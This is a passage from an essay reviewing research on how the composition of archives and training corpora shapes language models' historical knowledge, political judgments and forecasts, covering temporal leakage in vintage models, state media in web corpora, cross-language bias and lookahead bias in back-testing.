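All these comparisons depend on the cutoff, but text or facts from after that date can get into a vintage model's training. This temporal leakage is hard to prevent. When Levine and colleagues asked a version of talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who first won the presidency in 1932, after the model's cutoff. It also listed several New Deal laws. The released model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

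Modern text can get into historical training data when a library catalogue gives the wrong date for a book, or when a reprint of an old text includes a modern introduction and footnotes. Levine and colleagues removed documents containing phrases that looked too modern, but some modern text still got through. Luo and colleagues attributed two leaks to serials, which catalogues may date by the year the series began. Their model, TypewriterLM, gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia was founded, probably because the training data included a later volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the likely source was the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

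Under the stricter standard, no vintage model that Luo and colleagues tested recalled more than 0.1 percent of events after its cutoff. This low rate is evidence against leakage only if the model can recall earlier events. TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, showed no leakage, but it got no earlier event fully right. Later values and attitudes could also leak, and they are harder to detect than a leaked date.

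Post-training can also introduce modern influences. Talkie's makers first trained it to answer questions using old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then used Anthropic's Claude models to grade its replies and hold practice conversations with it. After this process, an earlier version wrote in numbered lists like those in modern web articles. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by limiting answers to words from the historical source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They still used modern models to write some of the instructions and select examples.

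Leakage is most serious when researchers use a vintage model to test forecasting or measure how much probability it assigns to later events. It also makes comparisons less reliable in studies of uneven archives, because a model may have learned about 1890 from a historian writing in 1990.

### Whether modern models can write as the past did

Researchers would not need to train a model from scratch if an ordinary one could set aside what it learned from modern text. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They compared it with GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, and used a separate classifier to estimate when each continuation seemed to have been written.

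The researchers compared the estimated dates with those for real passages, using the divergence measure that Beelen and colleagues applied to newspapers, where 0 means identical distributions. GPT-1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o scored 0.310 after seeing one example of period prose and 0.350 after seeing 20, so more examples didn't help. A smaller version of GPT-4o scored 0.002 after fine-tuning, which continued its training on about 2,000 period passages.

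People were better than the classifier at telling generated text from real period text. Underwood and colleagues chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time, such as beriberi, which many then blamed on a fungus. They gave expert readers four answers to the same question and asked which one came from the period. Readers chose the real passage 56 percent of the time, the fine-tuned model 30 percent, GPT-4o 10 percent and its smaller version 4 percent. If the fine-tuned model's answers had been indistinguishable from the real passages, readers would have chosen the two about equally often.

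Newer models have made some of these results out of date. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context. One asks how the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have judged, in 1922, the British politician Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. Basu gave the credit to Indians, while one of the wrong answers comes from a colonial government report that credits Macaulay.

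For models whose probabilities are available, the researchers measured whether the model assigned the real answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Talkie scored higher than its modern twin on every type of question.

| Type of question | Talkie | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing for a given context | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

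The twin had scored higher on modern tests, so training text evidently changes which tests a model does well on, even when design and computing are the same. But both scores are low, and the twin can assign a higher probability to long, modern-sounding answers just because of their style.

When models wrote their own answers, two commercial models scored far higher than talkie's chat version. On writing for a given context, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra 71.4, compared with 32.9 for talkie and 26.0 for GPT-4o. Real period answers average 90 on this scale. GPT-6 Astra also matched the style of the requested date better than talkie did, perhaps because talkie's corpus contains more text from its later decades and it was never trained to tell the decades apart.

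The commercial models still tend to caricature the past. Underwood and colleagues found that they used "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and made women exaggeratedly pious. So even a model that knows a lot about a period may reproduce a later stereotype of it. Training a separate model on old text avoids that stereotype, but the model then depends heavily on whose writing was published.

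### Whose 1930

Polay, Farr and Jack, two doctoral students in history and one in computer science, made this objection to talkie in *The Archive is Not a Toy*. They argued that its corpus of published English is probably dominated by white, male and elite writers, and that the model presents those writers' views as the views of 1930. When they asked whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, it refused and said that Black professors should teach only Black pupils. Many Americans held that view in 1930, but a user who takes the chatbot as representative of its time would learn nothing about what Black parents and professors thought.

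Polay and colleagues also object to how the team chose its sources. Duvenaud said on a podcast that 1930 was the latest date with almost no legal difficulties, and the team drew on collections that were ready to use. Farr met Levine and Radford five months before the release and asked what the corpus would exclude and how they would acknowledge the gaps. By Farr's account, they showed little interest and considered the questions outside the project's scope.

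Levine and colleagues acknowledge some limits in the announcement. They kept to English because checking the data requires close familiarity with the sources, and they call adding other languages a high priority, partly to include more diverse perspectives. They also warn that talkie's outputs can be offensive. But their list of sources includes no handwritten records, and expanding to more languages would not add the people whom printers ignored in every language. Polay and colleagues concede that the sources for anything close to a full archive don't exist in machine-readable form.

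Some of Polay and colleagues' criticisms concern the chatbot more than the archive. After the release, the chatbot's team added software that hides flagged replies behind a button marked "Show it anyway". Polay and colleagues would prefer a warning that the answer is a narrow and incomplete view of the past. A warning would be more accurate, but neither a warning nor a filter changes what the model learned. Their request for the training data is more useful, because outsiders need the data to check how narrow the corpus is.

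In late May 2026, talkie's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, listed no public datasets and only the three models from April: talkie before and after post-training, and the modern twin. In April, the team had hoped to release a model comparable to GPT-3 that summer and estimated that its corpus could grow to more than a trillion tokens. Levine and colleagues still described the larger model as a plan in their September announcement. A corpus four times as large could make talkie far more capable without making it more representative.

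In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026), Poibeau argues that such models reflect the archives that survive, not past minds or populations. The paper separates the claims they might be used to support into claims about texts, about public discourse and about a whole population, each of which needs more evidence than the one before. Talkie could help show which phrases were common in its sources, but a claim about what Americans believed in 1930 would need evidence from people who published nothing. Underwood and colleagues likewise acknowledge that *Chronologic*, a test based on published writing, mostly represents elite experience, even though they deliberately added books by women, a formerly enslaved man's autobiography and works published in Bombay and Tokyo.

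### The missing comparison

None of these experiments changes the balance of an archive while keeping its size, period and transcription quality the same. Luo and colleagues note that they did not study how the mixture of sources affected TypewriterLM, and nobody appears to have trained matched large models on balanced and unbalanced archives. There is good evidence that exposure and OCR quality matter, but how much the skew of today's scans changes a large model still has to be inferred from that evidence.

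A direct test could use the Victorian press. Researchers could train one model on newspapers in the proportions that libraries have scanned, and another on the same number of words in the proportions given by Mitchell's directories. They would need to repeat each training run several times, because models trained on the same text still differ by chance. They could then ask the models about events that mainly one kind of newspaper covered. A small version would be cheap, since Underwood and colleagues estimated that GPT-1914 would have cost $1,440 to train. But small models learn so few rare facts that they might show no difference where large ones would.

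The balanced corpus would also have to come from already scanned newspapers. Researchers could repeat the few Radical titles or discard some of the many Liberal ones, but repetition adds no new facts, and discarding makes both models worse. Either approach would measure the effect of changing the proportions, but not what a model would learn from the 80 percent of titles still unscanned in 2021.

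## Differences in political and moral judgment

A different mix of sources might change a model's judgments as well as its knowledge. It could affect, for example, whether a model calls an uprising a crime or a government legitimate. Without a direct experiment on archives, the closest evidence comes from research on China, where the state controls much of what people can publish.

That research concerns censorship and publicity on the modern web. Both are deliberate and coordinated, while a library that scans one newspaper before another is rarely trying to persuade anyone. But in each case an institution decides which text is easy to obtain, and models learn from that text.

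### Two Chinese encyclopedias

In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared language tools trained on Chinese Wikipedia and on its mainland rival, Baidu Baike. China has blocked all of Chinese Wikipedia since 2015. Baidu Baike had about 16 million entries in 2019, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. Baidu Baike's staff review edits before publication, and on sensitive pages contributors may cite only government media. When the researchers tried to create an entry on the "June Fourth Movement", the protests of 1989, the site returned an error.

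The tools were word embeddings, an older technology than today's language models. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. For a word $t$, a set of positive words $A$ and a set of negative words $B$, the researchers calculated

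$$s(t,A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(t,a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(t,b).$$

If "election" had an average cosine similarity of 0.30 with the positive words and 0.20 with the negative ones, it would score 0.10. One pair of word sets followed the themes of Chinese propaganda, contrasting stability and prosperity with chaos and decline. The other pair came from a general dictionary of praise and blame. The table gives the difference between the two encyclopedias in standard deviations. A negative number means Baidu Baike was less favorable than Wikipedia.

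| Subject | Propaganda themes | General praise and blame |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Chinese Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one. Most results were as the researchers expected, but on the general words, Baidu Baike's associations with activists and dissidents were no more negative than Wikipedia's. Yang and Roberts suggest that Baidu Baike contains too little about these people to produce strong associations. Wikipedia had more links to two thirds of the 18 people they checked, despite being a sixteenth of the size. This exception is the study's most relevant finding for archives, because a model trained on an archive that omits certain people may form weak associations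 with them rather than negative ones.

The researchers then used the embeddings to build classifiers that label news headlines as positive or negative. They trained them on about 5,000 headlines and tested them on more than 12,000 that mentioned politically sensitive subjects. The most accurate type of classifier got 82.8 percent right with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6 percent with Wikipedia's, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have seen almost no difference. But the two versions made different mistakes. The Baidu versions tended to rate headlines about freedom and protest more negatively. In one headline, Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. A Baidu version marked it as negative, although human readers and the Wikipedia version marked it as positive.

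Yang and Roberts could not isolate the effect of censorship, because the encyclopedias also differ in size and in who writes for them. China's block on Wikipedia has also reduced the site's audience and discouraged contributors, even those outside mainland China.

### State-scripted news in training data

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed up this work with six studies. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the Chinese government and 198,872 articles from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus built from web crawls, for long stretches of wording that matched these articles.

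About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the total and about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have collected most of the text. Commercial models also seem to have learned from this text. Given the first half of a distinctive 20-word phrase from state media, they completed it between 3 and almost 10 percent of the time.

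To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued training Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news in state-controlled media, and a third on random Chinese web pages. The two sets of news matched in topic and date. All versions then received standard post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time when asked about China in Chinese.

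The unscripted news and the web pages also made answers more favorable, but by less. Since the two sets of news covered similar events, the extra effect of the scripted news probably came from how it described them. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model described China as a democratic country, not an autocracy, while the version trained on random web pages still described it as an autocracy.

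This is good evidence that text can change a model's political judgment, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in commercial models. Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text, and the new articles came after the rest of its pretraining. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team's summary of its work, warns that recently added documents have more influence.

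The effect was strongest in Chinese. Among the other languages tested, it carried over most to Japanese, probably because Chinese and Japanese share many characters and therefore tokens. This fits Gaber and colleagues' finding that facts barely transferred between languages with separate tokens.

Waight and colleagues therefore expected commercial models to give answers more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English. They paired GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers, translated each pair into the same language, and had nine assistants compare them without knowing each answer's original language. The assistants judged the answer originally in Chinese to be more favorable 75.3 percent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time.

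The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more answers favored its government when the question was in that language rather than English. The team later tested GPT-5.5 on 38 countries and found the same pattern. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence of causation than the training experiment.

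### Which news stays open to crawlers

Governments can also gain influence because other publishers withdraw. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) identified 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual successor. They separated outlets under government editorial control from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of English-language state media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. The sharpest rise began in late 2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold. Li and colleagues attribute this fall to publishers blocking web crawlers.

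They applied the 2025 classification of outlets to every year, although it counts the American government's foreign broadcasters as controlled only because of a recent change. With the 2022 classification, the share rose from 33 to 82 percent. All state media made up only 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025, so even a large shift within this group may have little effect on a model's English answers.

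State media account for a much larger share of pages in languages with little text online. They supplied 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian ones, and in both languages more than half of those pages came from controlled outlets. In Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, the share was 7.7 percent, all from independent broadcasters. A set of digitized newspapers that would be negligible among trillions of English tokens could be a substantial part of a corpus in one of these languages, so the choice of which newspapers to scan might matter more there.

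Developers can try to correct such imbalances. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers applied extra filtering to Russian text, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's. Filtering may reduce propaganda, but it can't recover what Russians would have published without the law.

### Wars, borders and atrocities

The same model can judge a war differently depending on the language of the question. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, half pro-Russian and half pro-Ukrainian, in 112 languages. The balance is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, and can range from −100 to 100.

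The balance favored Ukraine in every language, but more strongly in Ukrainian (−70.5) than in Russian (−45.0). Chupilkin then assigned scores to countries by official language. These scores correlated positively with the share of people who view Russia favorably ($r = 0.57$ across 35 countries) and negatively with aid to Ukraine ($r = -0.71$ across 41 donors). Training text that reflects national opinion would produce this pattern, but Chupilkin did not trace any of the text.

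Poor command of a language could also explain part of the differences in scores between languages. The score closest to zero, −27.3, was for Sango, spoken in the Central African Republic. A model that misunderstood many statements and gave them middling ratings would score closer to zero, which on this measure counts as leaning toward Russia. That could affect the rankings of countries with less widely written languages, but it is unlikely to explain the 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian.

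Some models also agree with almost anything, which can look like a political opinion. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) canceled out this indiscriminate agreement by presenting each claim about the United States and China along with its reverse. The developer's country, the language of the question and the issue affected the answers about equally. Every model, including the American ones, leaned more toward China when questioned in Mandarin.

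The relative influence of a question's language and a model's developer may depend on the topic. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, tested Korean, Chinese, Japanese and American models. On factual questions, such as the name of "your country", answers mostly followed the language of the question. The models' national origins had more influence on answers about four East Asian disputes, including the ownership of the Dokdo or Takeshima islands and the women forced into sexual slavery for Japan's military. Only 64 questions covered disputes, and most of the models were small.

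Li and colleagues gave older models, including GPT-4o, state media articles before asking them about 251 disputed territories. Articles from a claimant's state media moved answers toward that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments usually write for foreigners. When the models received articles from all the claimants, their answers became more consistent across languages. These results show that sources supplied before a model answers can change its judgment without any change in training.

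A model may know the accepted account of a past atrocity and still write a false one on request. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) paired accepted and revisionist accounts of 500 events from 45 countries and regions. They asked five models for texts such as news articles and museum labels, and used three other models to judge the responses. When the requests were neutral, between 10.6 and 31.6 percent of responses were no closer to the accepted account than to the revisionist one. When the requests asked for the revisionist version, the figure rose to between 80.7 and 96.9 percent.

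The neutral figure reflects both slant and ignorance. When asked for a museum label about a major industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, the model invented a burst dam that killed hundreds of people. The intended event was the explosion of a nuclear waste tank at Kyshtym. The model's answer didn't match the accepted account, but it also had little in common with the Soviet version, which dismissed the event as a minor accident. The researchers selected the events without professional historians, and 84 percent of them came from seven countries, so the percentages can't represent history in general.

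### Whether models agree more than people do

If models learn from much of the same text, they might converge on one interpretation of the past. Celli and Spathoulas (2025), in *Cultural Biases of Large Language Models and Humans in Historical Interpretation*, gave three models and groups of three students short descriptions of 106 decades in places such as ancient Rome, China and Mexico. In one task they had to assign each decade to one of five phases of a theory of social cycles, such as growth or crisis. In another they chose among rise, apex and decline. The paper measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

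$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-\bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e},$$

where $\bar P$ is the observed agreement and $\bar P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If annotators agree 60 percent of the time and chance would give 40 percent, kappa is 0.33.

On the five-phase task, the models scored 0.330 and the students 0.091. On the three-phase task, the students scored slightly higher, at 0.253 to the models' 0.228. When Celli and Spathoulas suggested a standard sequence of the five phases as a starting point, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.274 for the models and 0.258 for the students. The models were clearly more uniform in only one of the three comparisons.

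Even that result may partly reflect how well each group followed instructions. The five-phase rules did not allow two crisis decades in a row, but the students broke this rule 11 times and the models 3 times. The rule also affects what the paper presents as its main evidence of cultural bias. All the students called China's 1960s a crisis, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose growth. Celli and Spathoulas call the students' answer Eurocentric, but the description the students read mentioned economic decline and the persecution of millions during the Cultural Revolution. The paper also lists China in the 1950s as an example of the crisis phase, so the rules would have required "growth" for the 1960s regardless of the annotator's view of Mao.

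Widely shared interpretations can leave out minorities. In *How LLMs Handle Cultural Bias*, Shujaa, Dorleon and Tang (2026) tested seven models on historical narratives of Asian minorities and found gender stereotypes, linguistic ethnocentrism and bias about whose knowledge counts. They recommend more diverse training data, better prompts and human oversight.

Deciding which view a model has marginalized is a judgment. *An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage* (2025) found that models often repeat dominant accounts of the past. In one example, it faults a model for leaving out the argument that a statue represents Southern heritage in the United States. A historian of slavery might think that argument had dominated for too long.

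### Moral values across countries and centuries

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared answers about values from five OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with surveys of representative samples of people. All five models gave answers closest to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

When the researchers asked the models to answer as someone from a particular country would, the newer models came closer to the survey results for 71 to 81 percent of countries and territories. The models had evidently learned something about other people's values but did not express them by default. That default could have come from either the corpus or post-training, as could models' omission of Indigenous forestry from their answers to Waddington.

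A model trained on old text can express old values. Talkie, for example, replied that it would not let a Black professor teach its child, though one reply is not enough to measure a model's values. *ProgressGym*, a 2024 project by Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, offers a more systematic approach. It includes versions of Llama 3 that were each trained further on text from a different century, from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Comparing these versions can show whether a model's values change with the era of the added text. But Llama 3 had already learned from the modern web, so even the thirteenth-century version may retain modern values.

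Even a model trained only on old text would reflect the values in surviving writing, not those of the whole population. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) and Poibeau both stress this limit. If a century's surviving books come mostly from clergymen, a model may reproduce the morals they preached without showing how many of their parishioners agreed.

### Training text or post-training

Companies and regulators could be responsible for much of the political slant in finished models, even if archives contributed nothing. Chinese rules require developers to restrict politically sensitive content, and *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* treats this as a separate source of bias from the training text. Post-training can change political answers. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Chen and others in which a small number of ideologically biased training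 examples shifted a model's positions, even on topics the examples didn't cover. They also cite a 2023 study by Feng and others that found political biases from pretraining text in the resulting models. Both stages can affect a model's political answers, and the dispute is about how much each contributes.

The best evidence that training text has an effect comes from studies that exclude post-training or hold it constant. Yang and Roberts used embeddings, which have no post-training, so the differences between the embeddings had to come from the encyclopedias they were trained on. Waight and colleagues gave all their versions of Llama 2 the same kind of post-training, so post-training can't explain why scripted news had a larger effect than other news. Neither result shows that text has more influence than post-training in commercial models, whose developers may work much harder to shape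 political answers.

Comparing models from different countries doesn't separate the effect of training text from the effects of a developer's other choices. Buyl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* that a developer's region affects its choice of training text, the languages it supports and its moderation policies. A Chinese model's praise for the Communist Party could come from any of these.

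If one model answers the same question differently in two languages, differences between developers can't be the explanation. But post-training may work better in some languages than in others. If a company trained its model mostly on English examples of balanced political answers, the model's Chinese answers might stay closer to what appears on the Chinese web. The gap between languages would then depend on both pretraining and post-training.

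Comparing two models with the same pretraining could isolate the effect of later training. Celli and Samal happened to include such a pair in *Monitoring Historical Cultural Hacking in Large Language Models*: the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and R1 1776, a version that the American company Perplexity modified to remove Chinese censorship. Celli and Samal asked six models to describe five countries at 50-year intervals from 1600 to 2000. R1's and R1 1776's ratings of the basis of elite power, such as force or wealth, had a correlation of only 0.34.

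Much of the difference may be chance rather than an effect of the modification, because each model answered only once. The correlation was even lower for the territory ratings, at 0.27, though removing censorship should hardly change how a model rates the size of France in 1750.

Present-day web opinion is harder to rule out than post-training. Waight and colleagues compared different kinds of recent Chinese text, and Chupilkin's correlations use current surveys and government policy. Old books and newspapers are probably a small part of most commercial training corpora, so a model's answers about NATO or Taiwan seem more likely to come from the modern web. Archives may have more influence on judgments about events that few people discuss online, such as a colonial tax revolt or a Victorian strike.

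Researchers could adapt the Llama 2 experiment to extend the proposed Victorian newspaper test from knowledge to judgment, without training models from scratch. They could continue training copies of one model, each on coverage of the same strikes from Liberal, Conservative or Radical newspapers, then give every copy identical post-training and ask it who was to blame. The results would show whether the politics of scanned newspapers can change a model's judgment, but not how much it has affected the models people use today.

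## Effects on estimates and forecasts

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. If 20 of 100 similar crises brought down a government, 20 percent is a reasonable first estimate for the next one. A language model may get a rough sense of how often things happen from its training text rather than from such a list. If that text leaves out some kinds of cases, the model's estimates could be wrong even if the text describes every case it includes accurately.

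### How missing cases change a base rate

In a hypothetical example, 100 political crises occur in well-documented countries and 10 end in collapse. Another 100 occur in poorly documented countries and 30 end in collapse. The corpus includes 90 percent of the crises in the first group. The table compares two possibilities for the second group. In one, the corpus includes 30 percent of the crises regardless of outcome. In the other, it includes 60 percent of the crises that ended in collapse but only 20 percent of those that did not.

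| Collapses | What happened | 30% of all crises recorded | 60% of collapses, 20% of quiet endings recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-documented countries | 10 of 100 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Poorly documented countries | 30 of 100 (30%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 18 of 32 (56%) |
| All countries | 40 of 200 (20%) | 18 of 120 (15%) | 27 of 122 (22%) |

In the first case, the pooled rate falls from 20 to 15 percent, because most of the missing crises come from countries where collapse is common. For a poorly documented country, 15 percent is half the true rate. A forecaster could avoid this error by considering only poorly documented countries, although that would leave just 30 cases.

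Narrowing the reference class doesn't help in the second case, where the recorded cases themselves give a rate of 56 percent. If the corpus holds a share $a$ of the collapses and a share $b$ of the quiet endings, then

$$\text{recorded odds}=\frac{a}{b}\times\text{true odds}.$$

Suppose the true rate of collapse in a poorly documented region is 30 percent, but collapses are three times as likely as other outcomes to enter the corpus. The recorded rate is then about 56 percent. Pooled across regions, the recorded rate is 22 percent, close to the true 20 percent, so a check of the overall average would miss the problem. If officials concealed collapses, making them one third as likely as other outcomes to be recorded, the region's recorded rate would instead fall to 12.5 percent. Knowing that a region is poorly documented therefore doesn't tell a forecaster whether to adjust an estimate up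 or down.

News coverage of disasters is selective. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a disaster in Africa had to kill 40 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe to receive the same coverage in American media. A model trained on that coverage would learn mostly about the deadliest African disasters and might overestimate the death toll of a typical one.

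Records of war deaths are uncertain too. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) used experts' judgments to attach a range of plausible death tolls to the figures in a widely used conflict database. Forecasters can use these ranges to see when a recorded toll may be too low, but the ranges don't account for massacres missing from the database.

### Old weather reports

The most direct evidence that models' estimates shift across historical time concerns the weather. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) gave six models 702 passages, mostly in German, from chronicles, newspapers and official records dated between 1500 and 2000. The models rated how warm each month had been on a scale from −3 to +3, where 0 is normal for the place and period. The researchers then subtracted climate historians' ratings from the models' ratings.

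All six models showed a bias toward warmth that grew by 0.13 to 0.34 points with each later century. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated sixteenth-century months 0.33 points too cold and months from 1900 to 1949 too warm by 1.01 points. It gave +2.5 to a report of an ice jam in January 1942, a month the historians had rated −3.

Creanga and Dinu then removed four-digit years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" and tested four of the models again. The trend barely changed in three of them and grew somewhat in the fourth. If the models had been using the dates to adjust for the climate of the time, removing the dates should have weakened the trend. Creanga and Dinu therefore suspect that the models apply a present-day assumption that the world has warmed, which overrides what the passage describes.

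This explanation is plausible but incomplete. An assumption that affected every passage equally would shift all the ratings by the same amount, so something in the text must still have differed between centuries. The passages still contained clues to their date, such as old spelling, two-digit years and the format of later statistical reports. Older passages are also harder to read, and the meaning of words such as "severe" may have changed. The passages from before 1900 included equal numbers of cold, neutral and warm months, while the later ones did not. That imbalance can't explain the whole trend, because Gemini's trend was slightly steeper among cold months alone.

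The effect is small for any single passage. The models' errors averaged roughly 1.3 to 1.9 points, and the year explained only 1 to 5 percent of the variation in them. But the trend remains when many passages are averaged, while random errors tend to cancel out. A historian who used these models to compare the 1550s with the 1950s would find about 0.5 to 1.4 points of warming that the experts' ratings don't show.

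The models were given the relevant record, so a missing scan can't explain their mistakes. A training corpus dominated by modern text might explain them, but the study didn't trace the bias to any training text.

### Places with a famous past

A model's knowledge of past events can also distort its estimates of present conditions. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed 27 models before-and-after satellite images of areas hit by 43 disasters. They asked whether the buildings were damaged, and sometimes began the request with a sentence naming a place. The control places had no well-known disasters.

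| Place named in the request | Damage reported on intact buildings | Damage reported on damaged buildings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The disaster's actual location | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A control place | 2.5% | 54.5% |

The images and questions were the same in each row, so the place name caused the differences. The name also affected decisions. In a simulation, models had one rescue team to send to either a damaged site or an intact one. They sent it to the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when that site had the disaster's name and the damaged site had the control name than when the names were swapped.

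Among the models whose knowledge the researchers could measure, better-known disasters produced larger effects, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The models might treat a town whose floods and earthquakes left little trace in the training text like a control place, and would then miss more of the real damage there. Wealth alone doesn't determine which places are well known, though. The place name that raised false alarms most was southwestern Haiti, where an earthquake struck in 2021.

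*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that the models' predictions were more accurate for richer countries and for countries where more people use the internet. Internet use explained between 8 and 24 percent of the variation in error between countries, depending on the model. A shortage of local text could produce this pattern, but so could any other difference between rich and poor countries that makes opinion harder to predict.

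The language of the question can also change an estimate. Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023), in *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes in the Israeli–Palestinian and Turkish–Kurdish conflicts. Its estimates were 27 percent (±11 points) lower when the question was in the attacker's language than when it was in the language of the group attacked. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the result shows how two users who ask in different languages could start a forecast from different death tolls for the same event.

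### How surprising later events are

Vintage models can show how unexpected later events look from an earlier date. Researchers give the model a short description of an event and measure how improbable it finds the text, in bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{-\ln P}{B\ln 2}.$$

Here $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the whole description, and $B$ is the description's length in bytes (in English, roughly the number of letters, spaces and punctuation marks). A 100-byte description with a probability of $2^{-150}$ scores 1.5. Higher scores mean more surprise. Dividing by bytes allows comparisons between descriptions of different lengths and between models that split text into different tokens.

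Levine and colleagues tested talkie on nearly 5,000 descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". The model's surprisal, a measure of how poorly it predicted the text, increased for events after its 1930 cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues tested models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, covering 1700 to 2025. Surprisal rose around the cutoffs of TypewriterLM and the other vintage models they plotted, while a modern Llama model's surprisal stayed flat or fell slightly. The increase began shortly before the cutoffs, perhaps because people go on writing about an event for years afterwards.

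These surprise scores depend on the wording of a description as well as the event it describes. A description that mentions television would probably score high on a model whose training text ends in 1913, regardless of what happened. The scores also don't show whether the model would have given a different outcome a higher probability, so they are at best an indirect measure of forecasting ability.

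Both lists of events are selective too. Editors at one American newspaper chose the first, and Wikipedia's volunteers chose the second. A famine that neither group included can't affect the results. TypewriterLM's training text is mostly American and British, so it may favor the same countries as the lists. Both teams averaged their scores by decade, which hides any difference between regions.

### Remembering the outcome

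Most forecasting tests use modern models. Researchers usually test them on events that have already happened, because waiting for new events can take months or years. This method is called back-testing. But the model may have learned the outcome in training, so what looks like a forecast may be partly recall. This problem is called lookahead bias.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

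Telling a model to ignore later knowledge only partly works. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only what was known before 2023. The models still did better on questions whose answers they could have seen in training than on questions settled after training. The instruction closed 48 percent of this gap overall and 91 percent on business questions, but only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics. The researchers suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

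Lookahead bias could therefore make forecasts about well-documented places look better than they are. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe the effect with a simple model. Suppose an honest forecast would have a Brier score of $b$, and memory moves it a fraction $w$ of the way toward the true outcome. The score then improves by

$$b\,w(2-w).$$

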